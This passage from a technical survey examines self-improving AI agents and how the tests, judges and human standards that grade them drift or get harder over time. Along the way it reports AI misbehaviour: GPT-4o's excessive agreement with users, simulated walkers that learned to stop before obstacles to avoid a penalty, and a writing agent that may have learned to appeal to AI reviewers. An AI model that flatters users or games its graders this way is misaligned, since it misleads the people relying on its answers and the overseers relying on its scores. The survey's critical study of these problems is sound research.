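$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

Suppose a voter compares two answers with a quality of 6 and 4. With a threshold of 5, the voter picks the first answer. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both, though the first is still better. Examining answers more closely and finding more flaws has the same effect as raising the threshold, and the data cannot distinguish the two causes.

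Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise. It remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and it appeared even on easy English prompts. It also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair of models, at 2.30 points a month. People who first voted in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than people who had arrived in 2023, which suggests that they had already become used to better AI elsewhere. These controls are imperfect because the data identify voters by network address, which several people can share, and do not include the text of the prompts.

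The models on the website improved over this period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. People judged the much better models about as harshly as they had judged the earlier ones, so an unchanged product would have seemed to get worse.

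Changing standards affect some success criteria more than others. A loop that keeps whichever version wins a side-by-side comparison should be fairly safe, because the voters' preferences between models were stable. A loop that counts acceptable answers is not safe, because an answer people would have accepted in 2023 may no longer be good enough. A judge trained on what people accepted in 2023 will keep approving such answers, so the score will stay flat.

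Standards can also become more lenient. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper. They did not know that the published idea would be the same both times, and they rated it 0.44 points higher on a ten-point scale the second time.

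Between the two rounds, the experimenters adjusted the AI system's judge to match the first ratings and tuned the system to pick the ideas the judge scored highest. This resembles one step of a self-improvement loop with human ratings as its success criteria. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, which would normally count as progress, but the score of the unchanged human idea had risen by more. After subtracting each researcher's change on the human idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45.

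Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning to a snapshot of human judgment brings only temporary gains, but the data support a weaker claim. The average change in the rating of the human idea was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the corrected gain includes both moderate improvement and harm, so the tuning may never have helped. Nearly half of the ideas were also the same in both rounds, which left little room for a difference. The experiment does show how easily a small change in the graders can look like progress in the agent. Like the voters on Chatbot Arena, the researchers who graded the ideas did not significantly change the relative importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

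Zhang and colleagues compare this with an earlier case. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that had made it agree excessively with its users. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model learned this from updates based on preference data from a single point in time, and OpenAI later over-corrected. But old data may not be the main reason, because fresh preference data would also reward agreement if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In that case the success criteria left out something users care about, such as honest criticism, and collecting the same kind of data more often would not have fixed them.

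A team can also change its standards unintentionally by changing its graders. In the study of Zara, one reviewer scored every batch of interviews until May 21, when a second reviewer joined and took about half of each batch. The second reviewer was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations. Zhang and Esposito estimate that quality rose by 0.53 between March and August, but the raw scores flattened. The stricter reviewer alone would have lowered the average score by about 0.4, enough to hide most of the gain.

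### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for graders revising their criteria as they see more output. The paper describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, asks the developer to grade some outputs, and picks the checks that agree best with those grades. Nine experienced practitioners tried it on a simple task, in which a model had to extract up to three well-known people or organizations from each of 100 tweets.

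Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected. The same five also changed the meaning of criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require this of only most names. Others were unsure how to handle hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", some wanted the model to leave Nike out, while others only wanted it to remove the hash sign. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." These changes happened within sessions of up to 40 minutes, so they were not a response to better AI elsewhere.

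The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Those grades reflected a standard that the participant no longer held. A self-improvement loop that used them would select against outputs the developer liked.

Criteria drift makes any rubric written before a self-improving agent's first round suspect, because later versions of the agent may fail in ways that early ones never did. Suppose a loop makes a report-writing agent more thorough, until its reports are too long to be useful. A rubric written when the reports were too short probably rewards completeness and has no criterion for length, so the score will stay high.

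However, following the graders' revisions is not always right. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that domain experts and ordinary users also changed their criteria after they saw a model's output. They were more inclined to add points about formatting and readability, and some of their earlier concerns became less prominent. The paper raises the question of how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. This is more worrying for experts, because their criteria come from knowledge the output may lack. A doctor who reads ten well-formatted answers may start to focus on layout and forget to check whether the answers mention drug interactions.

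The two practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have been correcting a rule that was too strict, or they may have grown used to a model's mistakes. Their grades alone don't show which. If the rule was too strict, the original test never matched what they wanted, and the new criterion is an improvement. If they had grown used to the mistakes, the old criterion was better, and a loop that adopted the new one would stop correcting those mistakes.

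## Does it help to change the tasks and the feedback but keep the standard of success?

It probably helps, though the evidence is still thin. In three recent experiments, self-improving agents did better on held-out tasks when the loop changed its practice tasks or feedback along the way. None fully rules out simpler explanations, such as a lucky run or a wider variety of tasks.

Keeping the standard fixed avoids the difficulty the EvalGen participants had, because nobody has to decide whether a new criterion is better than the old one. Lean checks proofs by the same rules whether the theorem is easy or hard. The loop can still change which theorems the agent attempts and what it learns from its failures.

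### Mazes and obstacle courses

The idea is older than language-model agents. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes together with neural networks that tried to solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it, so neither had a score to maximise. Over a single run the mazes became more complex and the networks continued to solve them. The designer has to choose such a threshold carefully, though. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, found that evolution stagnated both when the criterion was extremely strict and when they relaxed it completely.

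Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, pointed out two weaknesses of the maze method. Once a network had solved a maze, nothing pushed it to find a better route. The method also threw away any maze that no current network could solve, even if a little training would have been enough. Their own system, POET, pairs each obstacle course with a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It repeats three steps:

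1. It makes random changes to existing courses, such as wider gaps or higher stumps, and keeps only new courses on which an existing network scores between 50 and 300.
2. It trains each network on its own course.
3. It tests each network on the other courses and replaces the local one wherever a visitor does better.

The scoring rule is the same on every course. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and for effort, and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

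When Wang and colleagues trained new networks directly on three of POET's hard courses, the best of five attempts at each scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. Raising the difficulty step by step toward one chosen course, with the same training budget, often worked for the easier targets but not for the harder ones. POET also solved none of the hardest category when the researchers switched off the third step, which copies walkers between courses. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to move in a crouching shuffle. POET copied it to a course with stumps, where it learned to stand up, and then copied the upright version back. After 3,000 rounds of training, the upright walker scored 349 on flat ground, against 309 for the shuffle.

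This comparison favors POET, because the researchers picked target courses that POET had already solved. The step-by-step method had to reach one particular course, whereas POET could end up anywhere. That lack of a fixed target would be a problem for anyone who wants an agent to do a particular job, and it makes progress hard to measure, since no two runs produce the same courses. *Enhanced POET* (2020) improved the method and introduced ANNECS, which *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) describes as a count of the new environments that were neither too easy nor too hard and that some agent later solved. Self-improving agents mostly rely on a simpler check, a fixed held-out set.

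### A proof agent whose test gets harder

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to an agent that writes proofs in Lean. The agent can rewrite its workflow, prompts and tools, but its language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stays fixed. The first version, called the seed, writes one proof, checks it once and does not retry. A program that the agent cannot edit runs Lean on every final proof and rejects any with placeholders for missing steps. The agent's own reports of success do not affect its score.

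The test has 76 theorems at a time, which the loop draws from a pool of 365:

| Level | Content | In the pool | In the first test | Solved by the seed, across the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-step lemmas that the researchers wrote | 52 | 27 | About 52% |
| 2 | miniF2F, mostly school competition problems | 57 | 46 | About 18% |
| 3 | PutnamBench, from a university competition | 256 | 3 | About 0% |

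Li and colleagues chose this mix so that the seed would solve 28 of the 76, enough to give the search a useful signal. After each generation of up to three new agents, the loop updates the test as follows:

1. It looks at the champion, the agent with the highest score. Unless the champion solved more than 30% of the test, nothing changes.
2. It retires up to six theorems that every agent tested in that generation solved, starting with the lowest level.
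3. For each retired theorem, it checks how much of that level the champion solves. If the share is at least 70%, the replacement comes from the next level up, and otherwise from the same level.
4. It counts the new theorem as unsolved and recalculates the shares before making the next swap.

The last step keeps the test from getting harder too quickly. Suppose the champion solves 20 of the 27 theorems on level 1, or 74%, and the loop retires six of them. Moving the first one up leaves 19 solved out of 26, or 73%. After four such moves the champion has 16 out of 23, just under 70%, so the last two replacements come from level 1. Where it has a choice, the loop picks from the areas of mathematics where the archived agents have failed most often.

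### One agent as the yardstick

To keep scores comparable, Li and colleagues run the champion again on the new test. If $r_t$ is its score on the old test and $r_{t+1}$ its score on the new one, the difficulty coefficient becomes

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \cdot \frac{r_t}{\max(r_{t+1}, 0.1)}.$$

The coefficient starts at 1, and the floor of 0.1 prevents it from becoming extremely large when the champion does very badly. The search then multiplies every agent's score by the coefficient. For example, if the champion solves 39% of the old test and 32% of the new one, the coefficient is 0.39/0.32, or about 1.22, and the champion's adjusted score is still 0.39. In the experiment, the coefficient rose to 3.17 by generation 13 and then stayed there because the champions no longer solved more than 30% of the test.

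This takes one extra run of 76 theorems per update, far less than testing the whole archive again. But it is accurate only if the new test lowers every agent's score by the same proportion. Suppose an older, weaker agent solved 16% of the old test, and half of the theorems it solved were retired. It would score 8% on the new test, which the coefficient adjusts to about 10%. The archive still lists it at 16%, so the search will choose it as a parent more often than it should.

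The winner's curse is another source of error. Even on an equally hard test, the champion's second run will tend to be a little worse than its first, and the formula counts that drop as added difficulty. Li and colleagues used the model's most predictable setting but still saw its output vary on borderline theorems. If the winner's curse inflated each of the 11 increases in the coefficient by only 3%, the final figure of 3.17 should have been about 2.3.

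The held-out set gives a way to check the adjusted scores. It consists of 244 miniF2F problems that are not in the pool. For four of the agents, multiplying the raw score by the coefficient gives:

| Generation | Raw score | Coefficient | Adjusted score | Solved on the held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% | 1.11 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| 9 | 32.9% | 2.07 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
| 13 | 29.0% | 3.17 | 0.92 | 40.6% |
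| 15 | 30.3% | 3.17 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

The agents from generations 2 and 9 have almost the same adjusted score, but the generation 2 agent solved 95 held-out problems and the generation 9 agent solved 29, fewer than the seed's 31. Li and colleagues attribute such swings to the loop, which selects agents on the current test and not on the held-out one. The retirement rule may also contribute, because once a theorem has left the test, later agents lose no points if they can no longer prove it.

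### Nine agents against two

Li and colleagues also ran the same loop for 15 generations with a fixed test. The seed solved 12.7% of the held-out problems, the best agent from the fixed-test run solved 32.0%, and the best co-evolved agent solved 45.1%. The co-evolved agent solved 32 more problems than the fixed-test agent, a gap of about three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of held-out problems.

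But there was only one run of each kind, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and a single lucky edit can affect every agent descended from it. The generation-2 agent already solved 38.9%, when the coefficient was 1.11 and the test was still close to the original. So more than half of the final lead over the fixed-test run existed before the test became much harder.

The researchers also tested nine agents from the co-evolving run on the held-out set but only two from the fixed-test run. If both runs had produced agents with the same spread of abilities, the best of nine would beat the best of two about 82% of the time. This imbalance probably matters less than it seems, because the two fixed-test agents were the highest scorers of their run, and choosing by the loop's own scores would also have picked the co-evolved winner, which has the highest adjusted score in the table above. The bigger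 worry is how much the results would vary if each run were repeated.

According to Li and colleagues, the fixed-test run fell behind because its agents mastered a stable set of theorems and then mostly polished their work on those. This fits the earlier account of saturation, but the agents were not close to a perfect score. Even the generation-2 agent had left more than a third of a similar test unsolved. The explanation works only if most of the remaining theorems were so hard that different variants scored about the same on them.

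Changing the theorems did not change what the agent could learn from them. The most successful agents wrote a complete proof, read Lean's error messages, checked that the lemmas they cited existed, and tried again a limited number of times. Several agents tried to split a theorem into smaller lemmas, as the best hand-designed systems do. One such system, Goedel-Architect, solves 99.2% of the same held-out set with a different model. In the experiment, this approach kept losing because a plan with four proved lemmas and a failed last step scored zero, the same as no plan.

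### From walking to jumping

Iacob and colleagues mostly study judges that change, but in one experiment they changed the tasks instead. They used the hyperagents' robot task, in which the agent writes a reward function, a short program that gives the robot points during training. A fixed program trains a new robot controller with that reward function and measures how well the robot moves. During the search, the robot must walk forward at a given speed. The held-out task, which the agent never attempts during the search, is to jump as high as possible.

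Five searches used only walking on open ground as validation tasks. Five others began with two walking tasks, added two with a small obstacle after 20 evaluations, and added two with a larger one after 50. The obstacle was a corner made of two slabs, 0.8 meters high, in the robot's path. The robot had no sensors for seeing it, so it had to react to being stuck. Unlike in the Lean experiment, the old tasks stayed in the test, so an agent that forgot how to walk would lose points.

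Each search ran for 125 evaluations, and its best agent then wrote six reward functions for jumping. The score was the greatest height of the robot's torso, in meters, and anything above 0.3494 counted as a jump. The average score was 0.365 with changing tasks and 0.306 with fixed tasks. All five searches with changing tasks produced a robot that jumped, but only three of the five with fixed tasks did.

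A reward function that failed to load scored zero, which may have lowered an average. But the medians, 0.361 and 0.302, differ by as much as the averages do, so crashes are not the main explanation. The small number of searches is a bigger limitation. If the two methods were equally good, and eight of the ten searches produced a jump, all five in the first group would succeed about 22% of the time. The 30 jumping trials per group are not independent, because each set of six came from the same agent.

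The experiment also didn't quite keep the standard fixed while changing the tasks. On the obstacle tasks, the score gave less weight to speed and more to holding a steady direction, so the agents practised for a slightly different goal. The obstacles arrived on a timetable, whether or not the agents had learned to walk. This makes it a preset curriculum rather than co-evolution, in which the tasks would respond to the agent.

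Iacob and colleagues report that their results match those of the original hyperagents experiment, which kept its test fixed. That experiment used a different model, about 100 agents per run instead of about 21, and roughly twice as many robot trainings. So a fixed test can also produce jumping robots, and the obstacles may mainly have saved computation.

### Feedback that follows the agent's weaknesses

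A score shows that an attempt failed but not why. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, a system that changes the feedback about why attempts fail. It maintains a list of criteria about the agent's behavior, uses them to decide what to edit in the harness, and updates the list as the agent improves. RuHarness decides whether to keep an edit based only on success on the tasks, not on these criteria.

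In each round, the agent first attempts a set of practice tasks. A language model writes a report on every failure, noting where progress stopped and what else the agent could have done. It then proposes new criteria based on patterns in these reports, each a single sentence about something visible in the record of an attempt. For example, a criterion might require the agent to open and check the file it produced before declaring the task finished. A judge then reads every attempt and marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. The judge does not see whether the attempt succeeded, so it cannot simply mark every failure as a violation.

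New criteria have to pass an entry check. RuHarness rejects a criterion if it did not apply to more than 80% of attempts, if no failed attempt violated it, or if more than 90% of attempts violated it, including more than 90% of the successful ones. It ranks the active criteria by

$$U = D + 0.5\,C + P + 0.5\,N - 0.5\,Red.$$

- $D$ is the violation rate among failed attempts minus the rate among successful ones, counting only attempts to which the criterion applies.
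- $C$ is the share of all failures that violated the criterion.
- $P$ is how much more likely an attempt is to fail if it violated the criterion than if the criterion merely applied.
- $N$ is the share of failures that violated this criterion and no other.
- $Red$ is the overlap with the most similar other criterion.

Suppose 20 attempts fail and 20 succeed. Among the failures, 12 did not check the file, four did, and the criterion did not apply to the other four. Among the successes, three did not check, 12 did, and the criterion did not apply to the other five. Then $D$ is 12/16 − 3/15, or 0.55, $C$ is 12/20, or 0.60, and $P$ is 12/15 − 16/31, or about 0.28. If two failures violated only this criterion, and its greatest overlap with another criterion is 0.4, then $U$ is about 0.98. The ranking uses a cautious estimate of $U$, the value it has an 80% chance of exceeding, so a criterion based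 on only a few attempts ranks lower than it would by its raw $U$.

The ten highest-ranked criteria guide the next edits. The model proposes up to three versions of the harness, and RuHarness tests them on a separate set of validation tasks. It keeps the best one only if that version beats the current harness by more than five percentage points.

If an edit makes the agent check its files nearly every time, few failures will violate the criterion, the criterion's rank will fall, and another weakness will take its place. An active criterion becomes dormant when fewer than 5% of attempts violate it for three rounds, and becomes active again if that share rises back to 15%. RuHarness permanently retires a criterion after four dormant rounds, or if $P$ stays below 0.10 for three rounds.

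In one run on office tasks, the first criteria required the agent to run the scripts it wrote. Later ones required it to find the cause of any error, then to confirm that the output file existed under the right name, and finally to check that files existed before reading them.

Chen and colleagues compared RuHarness with five other methods on five kinds of tasks: information retrieval, office work, software engineering, coding problems and mathematics. The table shows average success rates, with each kind of task counting equally. "Held-in" tasks are the ones the loop practises on.

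| Model | Tasks | Starting agent | Best other method | RuHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Held-in | 54.6% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Held-out | 44.2% | 49.2% | 53.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Held-in | 33.6% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Held-out | 24.5% | 32.7% | 38.0% |

RuHarness has a bigger lead on held-out tasks than on held-in ones, as one would expect if its edits were more general. But the lead is modest. With each model, RuHarness solved 15 more of the 337 held-out tasks than the best other method. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment three times for only two of the ten combinations of model and task type. In those two, RuHarness beat the best other method by an average of 2.7 percentage points on 50 tasks and 6.5 on 36 tasks, or between one and three tasks.

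The most informative part of the study is a set of runs in which they removed one component at a time, using the Qwen model:

| Version | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Full RuHarness | 62.4% | 53.7% |
| All ranked criteria instead of the top ten | 59.1% | 49.0% |
| No criteria | 57.1% | 45.8% |
| Criteria frozen at the start | 56.5% | 44.4% |

With frozen criteria, the agent did hardly better on held-out tasks than the agent that had not evolved. It did worse than with changing criteria on all five kinds of task. The gap was largest on office work, where it solved 17 of the 50 tasks instead of 26. Chen and colleagues also conclude that stale criteria can be worse than none. The evidence for that is weaker, because frozen criteria beat no criteria on three of the five kinds of task, and their lower average comes from office work and coding.

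After a criterion entered the top ten, the agents violated it about as often in the next round and less often after that. Some of the decline could be chance, since a criterion tends to enter the list when violations are unusually common. But violations fell steadily only where RuHarness had accepted an edit, and showed no consistent trend where it had not, which suggests that the edits caused at least part of the decline.

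### What else could explain the gains

In all three experiments, the part that changes guides the search, and a check that the agent cannot edit decides whether it has succeeded. This limits the harm from a bad change. If RuHarness ranks a useless criterion first, the resulting edit must still improve the success rate on validation tasks. If the Lean loop picks an unhelpful theorem, the next comparison will be less informative, but a wrong proof won't count as correct.

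The agents could have gained from the variety of tasks rather than from tasks that followed their progress, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations. The co-evolving Lean run had 11 updates of up to six theorems, so it may have seen as many as 66 theorems that the fixed run never did. An agent that practises on more theorems has less chance to adapt to particular ones. A run that swapped in new theorems without making them harder would separate the explanations. For the walking robots, the equivalent would be a search that had all six tasks, obstacles included, from the beginning.

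RuHarness comes closest to ruling out such alternatives, because its frozen list differed from the changing one only in staying the same. But a single run of each version is weak evidence when the validation sets have as few as 26 tasks. On a set that small, an edit can pass the five-point threshold by winning only two more tasks, which can easily happen by luck. The judge also has to read every attempt for every criterion, so RuHarness may have used more computation than the methods it beat.

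Making a test harder does not necessarily make it more representative. The Lean loop moves toward university competition problems because they are next in the pool. A customer-service loop built the same way would move toward the most difficult requests, even if customers had started making different ones. A designer could instead update the tasks from recent use, but none of the three experiments included this.

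New tasks also can't correct a standard that was wrong from the start. If a loop replaced SWE-bench's bug reports with harder ones and graded them the same way, the agent could learn to fix harder bugs and still write the kind of code that the maintainers in METR's study rejected. Fixing that would require changing the grader.

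## Can the judge improve along with the agent?

A judge can improve during a search. The best-tested method is to use a fixed set of trusted answers, called an anchor, to decide when a new judge takes over. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses an anchor and evolves its judges in the same search as the agents they grade. Its clearest gains came in writing research papers, where no mechanical test exists, though only other AI reviewers assessed the results. In coding, it solved two or three more tasks than a search without an evolving judge, a difference well within the margin of error.

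The name goes back to the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who proposed in 1973 that species have to keep evolving just to hold their place, because the species around them evolve too.

### One workspace, several roles

The system combines two earlier ones. Like a hyperagent, each version is a single program that can rewrite all of itself. As in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the search judges a candidate parent by its whole line of descendants. Each version is a workspace with a meta agent and several agents that do other work. In the paper-writing experiment these are a writer, which drafts a paper from a title and abstract, and a reviewer, which accepts or rejects papers. The search then runs as follows:

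1. It copies the reviewer from the starting workspace and freezes the copy, which becomes the judge.
2. Until the next checkpoint, it either has a meta agent edit a promising workspace into a new one, or gives an existing workspace another task. If the task is for the writer, the writer drafts a paper and the judge accepts or rejects it. If the task is for the reviewer, the reviewer assesses a real conference submission, and a program compares the verdict with the conference's decision.
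3. At the checkpoint, it compares the judge with the reviewers in the archive, using only their results on real submissions.
4. If one of them scores higher, a frozen copy of it becomes the judge, and the search deletes every score the old judge gave. In a tie the old judge stays.
5. It returns to step 2.

Iacob and colleagues call the stretch between two changes of judge an epoch. Within an epoch, the search values a workspace by how often its agents succeed, and every role counts equally:

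$$\text{value} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of roles, and $s_k$ is the agent's average success rate on the tasks in role $k$. If the judge accepts 40% of a workspace's papers and the workspace's reviewer is right about 80% of real submissions, the workspace scores 60%. In the runs with GPT-5.5, between 59% and 90% of accepted edits changed code that more than one role used, so many edits help both writing and reviewing.

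Freezing the judge makes each epoch an ordinary search with fixed criteria, so the theory behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine still applies within it. That holds only if the vendor doesn't update the language model behind the judge during an epoch.

### Choosing the next judge

The search does not compare judges by their raw accuracy on the anchor, because a reviewer with a few lucky results could then take over. It uses a cautious score called best-belief. If a reviewer $e$ has been right $S$ times and wrong $F$ times, its score is

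$$BB_\epsilon(e) = I_\epsilon^{-1}(1 + S,\ 1 + F),$$

the $\epsilon$-quantile of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible accuracy is after those results. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the score is the accuracy that the reviewer has a 95% chance of exceeding.

Suppose a newcomer has assessed nine of ten papers correctly, and the current judge 85 of 100. The newcomer's raw accuracy is higher (90% against 85%), but its best-belief is lower (about 64% against about 78%), so the current judge stays until the newcomer has a longer record. The search also ignores reviewers with fewer than five results.

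If the search could measure accuracy on all $N$ anchor items exactly, each new judge would have to get at least one more item right than the old one, so accuracy on the anchor would never fall and there could be at most $N$ replacements. In practice the search estimates accuracy, and Iacob and colleagues prove that if those estimates are off by at most $\eta$, a replacement can lower the judge's accuracy by no more than $2\eta$.

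The 95% applies to one reviewer considered alone. The highest of several dozen scores is more likely to be too high, so best-belief reduces the winner's curse but does not remove it.

### Why the old scores have to go

Replacing the judge has little effect if the search still relies on the old judge's scores. Suppose a lenient judge accepted 45 of a writing agent's 50 papers, and a stricter successor accepts three of the next ten. If the scores are pooled, the acceptance rate is 48 in 60, or 80%, and the agent still looks excellent. If the old scores are discarded, the rate is 30%.

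Iacob and colleagues ran a control that kept the old scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the rankings of workspaces before and after a change of judge. The correlation is 1 when the order stays the same and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. In the control, it never fell below 0.90. When the old scores were deleted, it settled well below 1 in all three kinds of work and did not recover as new scores came in.

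Deleting results would disturb a ranking even if the new judge agreed with the old one, because estimates from fewer results are noisier. The ranking did not return to its old order, which suggests that the change of judge also matters, but a run in which the same judge rescored everything would show how much. The control also concerns rankings, and a different ranking is not necessarily better. In paper-writing runs with a cheaper model, the reviewer matched the conference's decisions 95.0% of the time with deletion and 92.9% without, each with a margin of error of more than ten points.

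When the judge changes, the search keeps every workspace and all results on real submissions, since those results never depended on the judge. In the paper-writing run, the line of workspaces that eventually won survived the judge's replacement, while many workspaces around it moved up or down.

Deletion is expensive, because the search has to pay for new evaluations to learn again what it knew about its agents. So the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, doubling each time. A run of 12,288 evaluations has its last checkpoint at 8,192. Even if the judge changed at every checkpoint and all earlier scores had to go each time, the search would process at most

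$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 8{,}192 = 16{,}383$$

old records. With a checkpoint every 100 evaluations, the worst case would be about 750,000. In general, doubling keeps the total below twice the length of the run, whereas evenly spaced checkpoints make it grow with the square of the length. The doubling also means that the judge chosen at 8,192 scores the whole last third of the run, and later judges should be the better ones.

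### Coding, where tests already exist

Iacob and colleagues argue that even when code has tests, a judge offers a second opinion that takes little compute, because reviewing a patch can take a single model call, while testing a coding agent means running it through a whole task. They compared the Red Queen Gödel Machine with a baseline search that ran hyperagents under the Huxley-Gödel rules with a fixed evaluation method. For coding, the baseline used only the tests.

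DeepSWE, the harder of their two coding benchmarks, has 113 tasks from 91 code repositories. They held out 28 tasks and kept all tasks from the same repository in the same group, so that an agent could not benefit from having seen a test project during the search. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the share of held-out tasks that each coder solved at different levels of the model's thinking effort.

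| Effort | Unmodified agent | Fixed evaluation | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the coder from the Red Queen search did almost as well as the unmodified agent did at high effort. But it solved only two more of the 28 tasks than the other evolved coder, 23 against 21. That gap of 7.1 points has a standard error of about 11, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The leads at medium and high effort, two tasks and one, come from the same 28 tasks and add little evidence.

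The Red Queen search also used more tokens before it created its best coder, about 587 million compared with about 429 million for the fixed search. But the fixed search continued to about 2.5 billion tokens without finding a coder that it ranked higher, so more tokens alone would probably not have closed the gap.

Better judging probably did not produce the lead. The judge changed 11 times, but only three changes came before the search had created its winning coder. Every judge before the last one accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests. On 337 patches that both the last judge and an earlier one had assessed, the last judge accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for the earlier judges. It also accepted fewer of the passing patches, 47% compared with 89%. Averaging accuracy on passing patches and accuracy on failing patches gives 64% for the last judge and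 52% for the earlier ones. Random guessing would give 50%.

So the only judge that could tell good patches from bad appeared after the winning coder existed. Its verdicts may have helped pick that coder out of the archive, but they did not guide the edits that created it. The first edit in that coder's lineage made the reviewer read source files before deciding, and also gave the coder a new workflow for checking what a task requires. So evolving a reviewer may have helped the coder mainly by leading the meta agent to write down what a correct patch looks like.

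On Polyglot, the set of programming exercises, the Red Queen coder solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7%) and the baseline solved 116 (69.9%). The standard error of the difference was five percentage points. The judges there became more lenient as they became more accurate on the anchor, a set of pull requests that people had accepted or rejected. The reviewers that won on it had narrower and narrower grounds for rejection, and the last would fail a patch only if the changed lines themselves showed a defect.

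### Papers that only other models have read

Research papers have no tests, so here the judge supplies the writer's whole score. In the runs with a cheaper model, a writer facing a fixed reviewer ended up with all 75 of its validation papers accepted. This is saturation again. When the search could replace the reviewer, acceptance stayed near 90%, which left some room for improvement. (Each run's own reviewer gave those scores, so they can't show which writer was better.)

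In the main comparison, each writer produced 100 papers, and a panel of four AI reviewers accepted or rejected them. The table also shows how often each reviewer agreed with the real decisions on 100 held-out conference submissions.

| Reviewer | Agreement with real decisions | Accepted from fixed-judge writer | Accepted from Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt from Sakana AI | 63% | 1% | 5% |
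| Published hyperagents reviewer | 73% | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-judge search | 88% | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen's own reviewer | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| Average of all four | | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Average without Red Queen's own | | 25.7% | 43.7% |

The last row excludes one reviewer from the panel because it evolved in the same search as the Red Queen writer. This lowers the ratio between the writers from 1.86 to 1.70, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on that reviewer. The Red Queen writer in the table also came from a longer search (222 million tokens against 42 million). But another Red Queen writer, found after 45 million tokens, averaged 38.8%, or 42.0% without the system's own reviewer.

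The gap is too large to come from which papers the writers happened to draw. The stated margins of four to five points are somewhat too small, because they treat each writer's 400 verdicts as independent when they cover only 100 papers, but even if the margins were twice as wide, the two ranges would barely avoid overlapping. The meaning of the verdicts is less certain, because all four reviewers are language models, which may favor the same kinds of writing, and no person read the papers. A search that rewards acceptance could have found prose that appeals to AI reviewers in general.

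### Proofs

For mathematical proofs, the anchor consisted of human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. The grader began with a short instruction to assign one of four labels. The first successful edit told it to list the steps a proof needs, check whether the student really proves them, and award 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. A later edit told it to accept proofs that differ from the reference solution or cite standard results briefly. The resulting grader was the most accurate on held-out proofs, and finding it cost a third as much as finding the baseline's best grader.

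The provers each attempted 20 held-out problems, and three graders marked every proof out of seven.

| Prover | Average, all three graders | Average without Red Queen's own grader | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built pipeline | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Fixed-judge search | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen search | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

Two researchers used the hand-built pipeline, a system of repeated checking and revision, to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. The Red Queen prover scored 0.26 points higher on average, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4. The lead disappears without the scores from the Red Queen system's own grader. That grader gave the Red Queen prover about 4.9 on average, almost a point more than the other two graders did, but gave the hand-built pipeline about the same score as they did.

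The grader is the most accurate of the three, so its higher scores may reflect merit that the others missed. Or the prover may have learned what this grader rewards, which is the mutual adaptation that the Proxy Compression Hypothesis describes. Human marks on the same 60 proofs would show which explanation is right. Without the disputed grader, the prover still scores higher than the fixed-judge search, at 4.03 against 3.60, but that gap too is about one standard error.

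Iacob and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed, using a different model. The full system's grader agreed with human grades on 67.3% of 548 proofs. A search that let the grader's code evolve but never used the new grader as judge reached 65.7%, so a grader can improve just by competing on the anchor. Using the new grader as judge is supposed to help the prover. The prover averaged 3.60 in the full system and 3.05 without this step, but the 95% intervals mostly overlap.

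### Correcting a reviewer that favored AI papers

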